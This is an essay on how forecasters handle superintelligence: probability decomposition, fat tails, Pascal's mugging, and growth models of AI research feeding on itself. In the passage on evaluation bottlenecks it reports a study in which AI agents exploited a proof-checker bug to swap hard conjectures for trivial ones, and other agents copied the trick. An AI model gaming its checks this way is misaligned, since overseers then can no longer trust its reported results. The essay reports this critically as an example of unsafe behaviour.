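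### Terms too vague to resolve

Suppose a forecaster predicts a 20 percent chance of superintelligence by 2050. In 2050 people might agree about everything AI systems can do and still argue about whether the prediction came true. This is a strong objection to giving a single number, and forecasters usually deal with it by choosing a proxy that is easier to check.

Hadshar compares several proxies for advanced AI. The superforecasters' median answers were:

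| Proxy | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
| One AI system passes four specified tests | Expected in 2060 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or AI changes the world as profoundly | 13% by 2070 |
| World output rises at least 15% above its previous annual peak in a single year | 3.8% by 2070 |

The four tests were a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, expert questions across many fields, programming problems like those in job interviews, and learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The answers in the last two rows come from a survey after the tournament, which offered no reward for accuracy. Still, the proxies measure very different things. Advanced AI would look remote in a report that used only the growth threshold, but likely this century in one that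 used Bostrom's opinion.

The growth threshold is the easiest to check, apart from the usual disputes about how to measure output. It compares output with the previous peak, so recovery from a recession doesn't count. But it measures economic effects rather than intelligence, and the world could pass it without superintelligence by growing as fast as the US economy does in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. A superintelligent system could also exist for some time before it affected output much, or cause a catastrophe before the year's figures were published.

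Forecasters can be inconsistent even when the threshold is clear. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8 percent chance of such growth by 2070 in a question that labelled it "transformative AI", but only a 3 percent chance by 2100 in a question about growth alone. The 2100 figure should be at least as high, because growth by 2070 also counts as growth by 2100.

None of these proxies tests for superintelligence. AI at roughly human level could meet three of them, and growth could come from many capable but unremarkable systems. A forecaster who wants to cover an intelligence explosion needs a different rule, perhaps a set number of years' worth of earlier progress within a set number of months, on a stated measure. Any choice will be somewhat arbitrary, so it is better to give several figures with their definitions, or to describe the possibility without a figure,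 than to leave it out. People can usefully discuss the danger of a "major war" before agreeing on how many deaths make a war major.

### Audiences and clients

A forecaster might leave out superintelligence because readers would stop taking the rest of the report seriously. For example, a careful unemployment forecast could help a government prepare for large job losses, but the minister may ignore it if a page about superintelligence persuades them that the whole report is science fiction. It's hard to know how often forecasters reason this way, since those who do have little incentive to say so.

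Economists have particular reasons for caution. Long-range economic forecasts that include climate change can use projections from the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. AGI has no comparably accepted source, so economists would have to defend the AI forecast as well as the economic one. They may also suspect that people who work on AI overrate its importance. And nobody expects every economic forecast to discuss commercial fusion power, which doesn't exist yet either, though that is a better reason to leave AGI out of a forecast of next year's growth than out of one that runs to 2070.

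Karger and his co-authors discuss a version of the audience problem in their 2022 report. Policymakers might ignore a risk to a billion lives if its probability were below some "noticeability threshold", such as 1 percent, which would tempt a worried forecaster to exaggerate. Karger and his co-authors argue that researchers should educate policymakers instead, because distorting the forecasts would damage the researchers' credibility. The same argument applies to rounding an awkward risk down to zero. People also don't necessarily dismiss a risk because its probability is low. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the tournament's participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among ways of reducing existential risks, superforecasters gave AI the largest share, despite their low estimates.

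Funders can also have legitimate reasons to restrict a forecast. The institute left questions about engineered pathogens out of the main tournament because its funders worried that the answers might help someone cause a catastrophe. It asked about them in the later survey, and Hadshar explains the omission in a footnote. A similar worry could justify withholding details of how an AI system might do enormous damage, but the forecaster could still say that they had considered the possibility.

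The most convincing reason for leaving out superintelligence is that the client asked a narrower question. A hospital that wants to know how many nurses it will need next winter doesn't need a discussion of it. Karger and colleagues also defend short horizons for much larger questions. They use economic modelling to argue that policymakers can often replace long-range forecasts with a series of short-range ones, with acceptable drawbacks, as long as they can still change course when new information arrives.

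An intelligence explosion could remove that ability. If several years of AI progress happened in a few months, an annual forecast or a law that takes two years to pass might come too late to be useful. A short horizon can therefore justify leaving superintelligence out of a forecast of what will happen by a certain date, but not out of a decision about what to prepare for after that date. Vinge's reason for planning around a world without a singularity is also limited, because it applies only to choices that a singularity wouldn't change. Missing data, unscorable outcomes and vague definitions can justify leaving a number out of a forecast or a plan, but they don't justify leaving out superintelligence altogether, since a forecaster can still mention it and explain why there is no number.

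## What does the exclusion do to the numbers?

Leaving out superintelligence can make a risk estimate far too low, barely change it, or make it too high. The effect depends on how likely superintelligence is and how much more or less dangerous it would make the world. The calculations in this section use invented probabilities to show the arithmetic, except where a source is named.

### Three figures for one risk

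Let H be a harm, such as an AI catastrophe that kills at least a million people by 2050. Let S be the excluded scenario, in this case the arrival of superintelligence by the same date. Either S happens or it doesn't, so the probability of the harm has two parts:

P(H) = P(H|S) · P(S) + P(H|not S) · P(not S)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(H|S) is the chance of the harm if superintelligence arrives. This formula is the law of total probability, the same one used to calculate the 22 percent chance that the family driving to the airport would be late.

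Suppose superintelligence has a 5 percent chance of arriving. The harm has a 20 percent chance of happening if it does and a 0.5 percent chance if it doesn't. Then:

- Harm with superintelligence: 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%
- Harm without superintelligence: 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.475%
- Total: 1.475%

A forecaster who excludes superintelligence could publish either 0.5 percent, the conditional probability of the harm if superintelligence doesn't arrive, or 0.475 percent, the joint probability that the harm happens and superintelligence doesn't arrive. Both are correct, but the total risk, including superintelligence, is about three times as large. Superintelligence accounts for about 68 percent of that total, even though it has only a 5 percent chance of arriving.

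The result is very sensitive to P(S), as these figures show when the other two inputs stay the same:

| Chance of superintelligence | Harm without it | Total risk | Share of total from superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.50% | 0.52% | 4% |
| 1% | 0.50% | 0.70% | 29% |
| 5% | 0.48% | 1.48% | 68% |
| 20% | 0.40% | 4.40% | 91% |

Superintelligence contributes as much risk as everything else combined when 0.20 × P(S) equals 0.005 × (1 − P(S)), which happens when P(S) is about 2.4 percent. Most people would call that unlikely, so a forecaster could be right that superintelligence is unlikely and still leave out half the risk by excluding it.

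The joint figure is a lower bound on the total because the missing part, P(H and S), can't be negative, though the estimate can still be too high if the forecaster has overestimated the ordinary risks. The conditional figure can exceed the total, because superintelligence might make some harms less likely. In the scenario from Vinge's talk, for example, a singularity might have relieved the environmental stress that leads to nuclear confrontation.

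Suppose a deadly pandemic has a 10 percent chance of happening this century without superintelligence, but a 4 percent chance with it, because better vaccines would arrive sooner. If superintelligence has a 30 percent chance of arriving, the total risk is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 percent. The 10 percent figure, which is conditional on no superintelligence, is higher than the total risk, and the 7 percent joint probability of a pandemic and no superintelligence is lower. A forecaster who excludes superintelligence therefore can't assume that the published number is conservative without saying whether it is conditional or joint.

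### Medians hide unlikely outcomes

Economic forecasters often report a median, the outcome at the 50th percentile. Suppose growth over the next decade has a 95 percent chance of averaging 2.5 percent a year and a 5 percent chance of an intelligence explosion raising that average to 15 percent. The median is 2.5 percent, the same as if an explosion were impossible. The mean is 0.95 × 2.5 + 0.05 × 15, or about 3.1 percent.

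The gap widens as growth compounds. After ten years, the economy is 28 percent larger in the ordinary case and about four times its original size in the explosive one. The median increase is 28 percent, but the mean is 42 percent. The median would stay at 28 percent until the chance of an explosion reached half.

The median and the mean are both valid. A shopkeeper who wants to know what will probably happen should use the median, while a pension fund adding up possible gains and losses needs something closer to the mean, and preferably the whole range. But leaving out an intelligence explosion can make a difference even if the median stays the same.

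Something similar happens when forecasters combine several people's answers. If six people put a risk at 0.4 percent and four put it at 10 percent, the median is 0.4 percent and the mean is 4.2 percent. One extreme answer can't distort the median, but the median also doesn't reflect how high the minority puts the risk.

### Ordinary risks can shrink too

Excluding superintelligence can also lower the estimate of a harm that superintelligence wouldn't cause. Superintelligence is more likely if AI progresses quickly, so a forecaster who sets aside every future that contains it also sets aside many futures with fast progress. Similarly, a study of minor car accidents that dropped every driver who had ever had a major one would make minor accidents look rarer than they are, because the remaining drivers would be more careful than average.

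Suppose AI progress could be slow, medium or fast, with these probabilities:

| | Slow | Medium | Fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of this pace | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Chance of superintelligence at this pace | 0% | 5% | 40% |
| Chance of this pace, given no superintelligence | 34.9% | 44.2% | 20.9% |
| Chance of a serious cyberattack at this pace | 10% | 20% | 40% |

The chance that superintelligence doesn't arrive is 0.30 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60, or 86 percent. The chance of fast progress without superintelligence is 0.30 × 0.60, or 18 percent. Dividing 18 by 86 gives the 20.9 percent in the table, so assuming "no superintelligence" cuts the chance of fast progress by almost a third, from 30 percent.

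The overall chance of a serious cyberattack is 0.30 × 10 + 0.40 × 20 + 0.30 × 40, or 23 percent. With the probabilities in the third row, it falls to about 20.7 percent. This calculation assumes that, at any given pace of progress, an attack is equally likely with or without superintelligence. If superintelligence itself made attacks more likely, excluding it would understate the risk by more.

A drop from 23 to 20.7 percent is fairly small, and many forecasts have much larger errors. But the drop grows as superintelligence becomes more likely. If the chances of superintelligence were 0, 20 and 90 percent at the three speeds, the estimate for cyberattacks would fall from 23 to about 16 percent.

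A forecaster can avoid this effect by keeping the original chances of slow, medium and fast progress and leaving out only what superintelligence itself would do. Under the same assumption, the estimate is again 23 percent. But the forecaster would then need to describe the exclusion differently, because "this forecast assumes that superintelligence does not arrive" implies a lower chance of fast progress.

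### When the analysis itself may be wrong

A forecaster who thinks superintelligence has almost no chance of arriving might put the risk from it at one in a billion and move on. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such small numbers deserve suspicion. A calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is a catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the law of total probability gives:

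P(X) = P(X|A) · P(A) + P(X|not A) · P(not A)

Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that calculates the risk of a catastrophe as one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance that the catastrophe happens if the report is flawed. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

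One in a thousand is a low estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which suggests that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Papers can also contain serious errors without being retracted.

Physicists make such errors too, even when they know the stakes are high. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15. The scientists understood the relevant physics well, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

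Ord and colleagues also examine an analysis of whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York, could produce "strange matter" that would consume the Earth. The analysis used about 30 steps and put the risk below two in a billion per year. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of failing. The accelerator had already run for five years when two other researchers noticed a gap in the safety case, which treated the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety even though nobody would be around to observe a planet that hadn't survived. The corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, but it relied on further assumptions that could also be wrong.

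A physicist quoted in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) went much further and spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can check an argument reliably enough to justify a number that small. If the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and disaster had a one in a billion chance of happening if it was, the risk would be about 10⁻¹³. That is still tiny, but it is a billion billion billion times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

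The correction matters much less for ordinary risks. Ord and colleagues point out that it might change an estimate of 10 percent to 10.001 percent, a negligible difference. The possibility of error can also lower an estimate, and someone who calculates a 99.999 percent chance of disaster should usually revise it down. But an estimate of one in a billion is so close to zero that the correction can do little except raise it.

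For a forecast of AI, A includes the assumption that the model covers everything important. The human-only growth model described earlier rules out an intelligence explosion, so P(X|A) is zero. P(X) can still be well above zero, because the assumption that only humans do research may be false. This problem is easier than the one Ord and colleagues faced, because a forecaster who deliberately leaves out superintelligence knows which assumption might fail, whereas they had to allow for mistakes that nobody had found.

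More arguments can reduce the remaining uncertainty, as long as they don't share a weakness. Suppose someone has two reasons to think an intelligence explosion is impossible, and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the reasons are independent, the chance that both are wrong is only 1 percent. But if both assume that AI will always need humans to choose research projects, the chance that both are wrong could be close to 10 percent.

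Some forecasters give a low number that already allows for their own mistakes, so a further correction would count the same uncertainty twice. Ord and colleagues' argument applies more clearly to a number calculated from a model than to a person's overall judgement.

### Fat tails

The calculations so far treat every AI catastrophe that kills at least a million people as equally harmful. In the first example, suppose a catastrophe without superintelligence would kill one million people and a catastrophe with it would kill one billion. Catastrophes without superintelligence then add 4,750 expected deaths (0.475 percent of a million), and catastrophes with it add 10 million (1 percent of a billion). Superintelligence would account for half of the expected deaths even if its chance of arriving were only about 1 in 40,000.

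The economist Martin Weitzman studied this problem in climate change. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, describes a race between how quickly probabilities fall and how quickly damages rise as outcomes become more extreme. Suppose the possible losses increase tenfold at each step, while their probabilities fall either fivefold or fiftyfold:

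| Loss | Probability falls fivefold | Expected loss | Probability falls fiftyfold | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 10% | $100 million | 10% | $100 million |
| $10 billion | 2% | $200 million | 0.2% | $20 million |
| $100 billion | 0.4% | $400 million | 0.004% | $4 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.08% | $800 million | 0.00008% | $0.8 million |

Leaving out the trillion-dollar loss removes more than half of the expected loss when probabilities fall fivefold, but less than 1 percent when they fall fiftyfold. An analyst therefore has to know how fast the probabilities of the worst outcomes fall before leaving them out, and past data can't show this if those outcomes have never happened.

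A probability distribution has a "fat tail" if the probabilities of extreme outcomes shrink more slowly than exponentially. Weitzman compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution for how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Both have a median of 3°C and put a 15 percent chance on at least 4.5°C. But the chance of at least 10°C is 1.4 percent in the fat-tailed distribution, about 20,000 times the chance in the thin-tailed one (about 7 in 10 million). Evidence about moderate warming would do little to show which distribution is right.

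Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that uncertainty about a system's basic workings tends to produce fat tails. If nobody knows which of several distributions is correct, the forecast has to average over them, and the distributions that give extreme outcomes the most probability dominate the tails of that average. He objects to setting small, imprecise probabilities "precisely to 0". His "dismal theorem" shows that, under certain assumptions, society would be willing to give up almost everything to avoid the worst climate outcomes.

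That conclusion can't sensibly guide spending, as Weitzman himself accepts. Nordhaus (2010) notes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. One of them, identified by Pindyck (2010) in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, is that the value of an extra unit of consumption becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. In his simplified model, the average value of an extra unit is 13 times normal if the distribution of warming has a thin tail, and infinite if it has a fat one.

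But if the value stops rising at 6°C of warming, when people in the model have already lost about 86 percent of their consumption, Pindyck's formulas give about 11 for the thin tail and 9 for the fat one. Neither result is infinite anymore, and the case for preventing climate change is now stronger under the thin-tailed distribution.

Pindyck is right that a fat tail isn't enough to justify drastic action. But his formulas also support Weitzman's main complaint that the answer depends too much on assumptions nobody can check. If the value keeps rising until 30°C instead of 6°C, the thin-tailed result rises from 11 to 13, while the fat-tailed one rises from 9 to about 28. This is why Weitzman calls infinity a "side show".

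Part of Weitzman's argument also applies to superintelligence. He contrasts climate change with asteroid strikes, whose probabilities scientists can estimate from known orbits and past collisions. Superintelligence has no comparable record, so nobody can use past frequencies to show that its worst outcomes are rare enough to ignore. Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in his list of possible catastrophes, though in 2009 he thought none of the others was nearly as critical as climate change. His argument can't establish that AI risk has a fat tail, but it is a reason to require a justification for leaving the tail out.

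### Can a tiny probability swamp everything else?

If a small chance of a huge loss can outweigh everything else, people could win any argument by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to cause vast suffering by magic if you refuse. The threat is almost certainly false, but the stranger can keep enlarging it until the expected harm exceeds the value of your wallet.

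In one version of the economic model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove a long-run extinction risk that seems "almost negligible". This is particularly true if AI would otherwise bring fast growth and the planner cared a lot about the future.

The concern that a tiny chance of superintelligence will swamp everything else is a serious objection to some ways of making decisions, but a much weaker one to including superintelligence in a probability estimate. Superintelligence can't raise the probability of a harm by more than the probability that it arrives. If that is one in a million, including it raises the estimate by at most 0.0001 percentage points. It can swamp the result only when someone multiplies the probability by the size of the loss.

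The philosopher Huw Price also doubts that the Pascal's mugging objection applies to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity.

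This reply won't convince someone who rejects those probabilities. But even the tournament superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent for AI-caused extinction by 2100 is about 1 in 260, and very few people would board a plane with those odds of crashing. Whether the risk is that high depends on the evidence, and philosophers can't settle it by showing that people should ignore a one-in-a-trillion risk.

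Ord and colleagues consider a related worry, that their reasoning would forbid someone from dropping a pencil because nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two imaginary risks cancel out. An intelligence explosion is different because people have described how it might happen and which decisions would affect it. A plausible mechanism doesn't make a disaster likely, but it is a reason to investigate whether those decisions would raise or lower the risk.

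According to *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that’s a good thing*, the simplest way to avoid Pascal's mugging is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, as the Comte de Buffon proposed in the eighteenth century. This works well against muggers, but if the threshold is one in a million, someone could also ignore 20,000 separate risks of one in two million each, which together amount to a 1 percent chance of disaster.

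Philosophers haven't found a rule without such problems. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory in this area has at least one of three unattractive features:

- It recommends giving up any certain benefit, however large, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain.
- It allows people to pass up an arbitrarily large possible gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk.
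- It denies that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* goes further, arguing that accepting tiny chances of enormous value is more plausible than the alternatives. One problem with rejecting them, he says, is that some choices would then depend on remote events that those choices can't affect, such as events in ancient Egypt.

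*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) draws the opposite lesson from the same paradox, that people can stop using a formal method if it gives absurd results when values are huge. This seems reasonable for the most extreme cases, but it would be a poor reason to ignore a 1 percent risk, since insurers and engineers deal with risks of that size all the time. Pindyck similarly argues that a small but significant chance of climate catastrophe can justify expensive precautions, even without fat tails or infinite losses.

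Pindyck also explains why the size of a potential loss isn't enough to determine how much to spend on preventing it. If society would give up 10 percent of its income to prevent each of twelve possible catastrophes, it would need 120 percent of its income to prevent them all. Money for reducing the risk from superintelligence has to come from the same budget as money for pandemics, nuclear terrorism and climate change. That is a good reason to compare the risks, but nobody can compare them using a forecast that leaves one out.

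### When leaving it out is harmless

Excluding superintelligence does no harm if including it would barely change the estimate, or if it would change the estimate but not the decision. A forecaster can check this with four questions:

1. How much could superintelligence add to the probability of the harm? The answer is P(S) × P(H|S). If the in-scope estimate is 0.5 percent and an error of a tenth is acceptable, the exclusion is harmless for any P(S) below about 0.05 percent, even if superintelligence would make the harm certain. If superintelligence would make the harm only 20 percent likely, P(S) can be as high as about 0.25 percent.
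2. Would the harm be much worse with superintelligence? If so, the forecaster should compare expected losses as well as probabilities.
3. Did excluding superintelligence also remove futures with fast progress? If it did, estimates of ordinary harms may be too low.
4. Would anyone act differently if the forecast included it?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out an argument that any existential risk from AI requires human weaknesses, which people already have good reasons to reduce. If so, there may be little need to spend much on superintelligence scenarios. The paper describes this last step as open to debate, and the step does look weak. A company might already want to protect its AI systems from thieves, for example, but the right amount to spend on security could be much higher if a stolen system might start an intelligence explosion. The argument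 works only if considering superintelligence would change neither the choice of precautions nor the amount spent on them.

A forecaster can answer the fourth question without a precise value for P(S). Suppose a regulator will require new safeguards if the chance of the catastrophe in the first example is above 1 percent. The in-scope estimate is 0.5 percent, and the total passes 1 percent once superintelligence has about a 2.6 percent chance of arriving. A forecaster who is unsure whether that chance is 0.1 or 1 percent can leave superintelligence out without changing the decision, but one who is unsure whether it is 5 or 50 percent would give the regulator the wrong answer by leaving it out.

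## How likely is the excluded scenario, on the evidence of 2026?

People who disagree about how likely superintelligence is mostly disagree about what will happen once AI systems do AI research. The growth model introduced earlier shows what the two sides would need to measure, though it can't settle the argument.

### When AI research speeds itself up

Applied to AI, Charles Jones's 1995 formula becomes

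growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

where A is the level of AI technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. As before, λ reflects how much extra research effort helps and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do the research and R grows in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

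Suppose the first doubling of A takes a year. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes about 19 percent less time than the one before, and ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) take 4.7 years. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, each doubling takes about 23 percent longer than the one before, and ten doublings take 30 years. Even this slower improvement matters for a forecast for 2100, though a forecast for 2030 can leave it out.

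AI research also needs experiments, which use a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10 percent to the final training of its models. Suppose research effort is the square root of the product of AI labour and computing power for experiments, and that this computing power stays fixed. A hundredfold improvement in A then raises research effort only tenfold, and progress accelerates only if λ/2 is larger than β. In the first example, λ/2 is 0.4 and β is 0.5, so progress slows down instead of exploding.

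Nobody knows how tight this bottleneck is. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues describe that study's findings as inconclusive. More capable AI might also need fewer experiments because it would choose better ones.

Computing power is unlikely to stay fixed, because better AI earns money that companies can spend on chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of feedback: progress in one field of research helps another, as when better software helps engineers design chips, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, fully automating software research and automating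 5 percent of other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

The real world would depart from such a model well before infinity. The model is more useful for showing that no single loop has to sustain an acceleration by itself. In a version that Cunningham and colleagues set out, the loops only need a combined strength above 1. If the software loop has a strength of 0.7 and two economic loops have 0.2 each, each would die out on its own, but their combined strength is 1.1. Showing that software improvements alone can't sustain an explosion therefore rules out only the fastest kind. The economic loops would probably take longer, which would give people more warning.

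*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues more generally that an economy can't turn its output directly into more workers but could turn it into more AI systems that do the same work. Doubling workers and machines would double output even without new ideas, and the extra researchers would also find new ideas, so output would more than double. The paper presents this as a relatively strong argument because the growth models behind it explain economic history fairly well. But people did the research throughout that history, so the models' fit is only moderate evidence about a world where they don't.

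### Why the loop might fizzle out

Two of Thorstad's objections fit this model. His claim that good ideas become harder to find is about β, and the kind of bottleneck he describes would stop R from keeping up with A.

The evidence that ideas get harder to find is strong. According to research that Genewein and colleagues cite, keeping computer chips improving at the usual pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But this shows only that β is above zero. An explosion is ruled out only if β is larger than λ or research effort grows more slowly than the technology.

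Genewein and colleagues reply that AI could supply the extra researchers. Effective computing power, which counts both better hardware and more efficient software, grows about tenfold a year, so a little over a year of growth would be enough for 18 times as many AI researchers. But on the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, AI companies already triple their research inputs every year, which makes an 18-fold increase about every 2.6 years. So far those increases have produced fairly steady progress in efficiency rather than an explosion.

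Bottlenecks could matter more. According to the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), how much AI speeds up a field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. If AI does 80 percent of the work on a project instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the project takes a fifth as long, and making the AI better at its 80 percent can't shorten it further.

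The same thing can happen inside the AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each account for half of the total computation. If AI makes one a hundred times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. They expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts it is good at and progress then stalls until it can improve the others. Some parts also have little room to improve, such as a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity and so can become at most twice as efficient.

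Ord expects that developers can't shrink the time each round of improvement takes towards zero. If he is right, only a finite number of rounds can happen by any given date, so capabilities can't become infinite. This rules out very little, because capabilities could still grow very fast. For example, if each round takes six months and adds the square of the current level, a level of 1 rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 in two years.

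Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the infinite case, which Ord doubts anyone in the field literally expects. A reader could therefore agree with them that an explosion won't happen and still expect superintelligence within a few years. Cunningham and colleagues ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI keeps speeding up its own progress even if the number of human researchers, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing.

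### From capability to power

Even very capable AI might change the world slowly. Genewein and colleagues mention the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI may be a "normal technology". On this view, even AGI could affect the world no more than the internet or smartphones did, and slowly enough for societies to adapt. For example, a drug designed by AI would still need laboratory work, clinical trials and regulatory approval before it could cure anyone.

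The economic evidence so far supports this. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Local opposition can also slow AI down. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

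Slow adoption outside AI companies is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because an AI company can use its own systems for research without first persuading any customers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while most firms notice very little.

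Sceptics can also use the distinction to make a better argument. They can say that AI could become superhuman at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can easily check, without far exceeding people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. But they acknowledge that a narrow system might discover something that makes broad progress much easier, such as a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples.

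### Other routes to superintelligence

Superintelligence would still be possible if recursive improvement stalled. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes three other routes: larger systems trained with more computing power, new methods, and large groups of AI systems that work together. The paper uses a demanding definition of superintelligence, a system more capable than large organisations of people.

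Genewein and colleagues start their case for larger scale from three trends. Each year, hardware improves about 1.5-fold, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. After ten years at that rate, someone could run more than a billion copies of an AI system for every copy today.

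*75x more capable than the best human human at AI research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates a 45-fold annual increase in training. It uses a higher figure for computing power and also counts improvements made after the main training.

The trend probably can't continue for that long. Ten years of 2.5-fold annual growth would raise spending about 9,500-fold, and no economy could pay for that unless AI had already transformed it. But Genewein and colleagues calculate that even without growth in spending, the cost of running a given AI system would fall fourfold a year. A job that uses $1 billion of computing today would then cost about $250,000 in six years. Today's AI would become extremely cheap to run, but running more copies wouldn't make it capable of new tasks unless the copies can do more as a group than one can alone.

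*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to accelerate research could produce a century of technological progress in just a few years. If "a few" means five, progress would be 20 times as fast as usual. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to bring new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies, along with large improvements in quality of life. Their claim about speed depends on such AI being developed, and progress in medicine or engineering probably couldn't go that fast without much faster physical experiments. Superintelligence could arrive before most of the century's worth of inventions, so it doesn't require the full speedup.

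Genewein and colleagues list seven bottlenecks on the way from AGI to superintelligence and something that might overcome each:

| Bottleneck | How it could slow progress | What might overcome it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Developers run out of good training data | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Resources | Money, energy and chips can't grow fast enough | Income from AI, and more efficient systems |
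| Methods | Today's neural networks can't reach AGI | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | More and better AI researchers |
| Abstraction | AI trained on human ideas can't form new concepts | Learning from the physical world, or large groups of AI systems |
| Evaluation | Nobody can quickly measure general superhuman ability | AI that writes and runs tests |
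| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Economic and military competition |

The evaluation problem looks especially serious for recursive improvement, because AI systems can only improve themselves reliably if they can measure whether a change made them better. In a study that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but they had no power to stop it. If an AI company had the same problem, its systems' scores could rise sharply while they learned little except how to cheat. That would be unsafe, even though it would slow progress towards superintelligence.

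The abstraction barrier is more speculative. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a modern AI system trained only on science from before Newton could work out quantum mechanics. They're probably right, but a person who never did an experiment couldn't either. If AI has to test its ideas in the physical world, the barrier would slow progress but not necessarily stop it.

A deliberate slowdown differs from the other bottlenecks because it depends partly on forecasts. If governments slow AI down because they think superintelligence is dangerous, they will reduce the danger. A forecaster who expects this can reasonably lower the estimate, but leaving superintelligence out of the forecast would remove one of governments' reasons to act.

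Genewein and colleagues conclude that nobody can rule out further acceleration over the next few years. They don't say how likely it is, and they work for a company that is trying to build AGI. Their list of bottlenecks is still useful, because anyone who thinks superintelligence is very unlikely has to believe that at least one of them, or some other obstacle, will hold throughout the forecast period.

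### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of the software loop's current strength. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1:

- The return to research, which is λ divided by β. They estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the answer is 1.
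- The extra research effort that developers get when their AI improves by one point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI.
- The number of points that come from a given improvement in efficiency. Tripling efficiency adds about seven.

A tripling of efficiency can lead to another tripling without outside help only if those seven points also triple research effort, which means each point has to raise research effort by roughly 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

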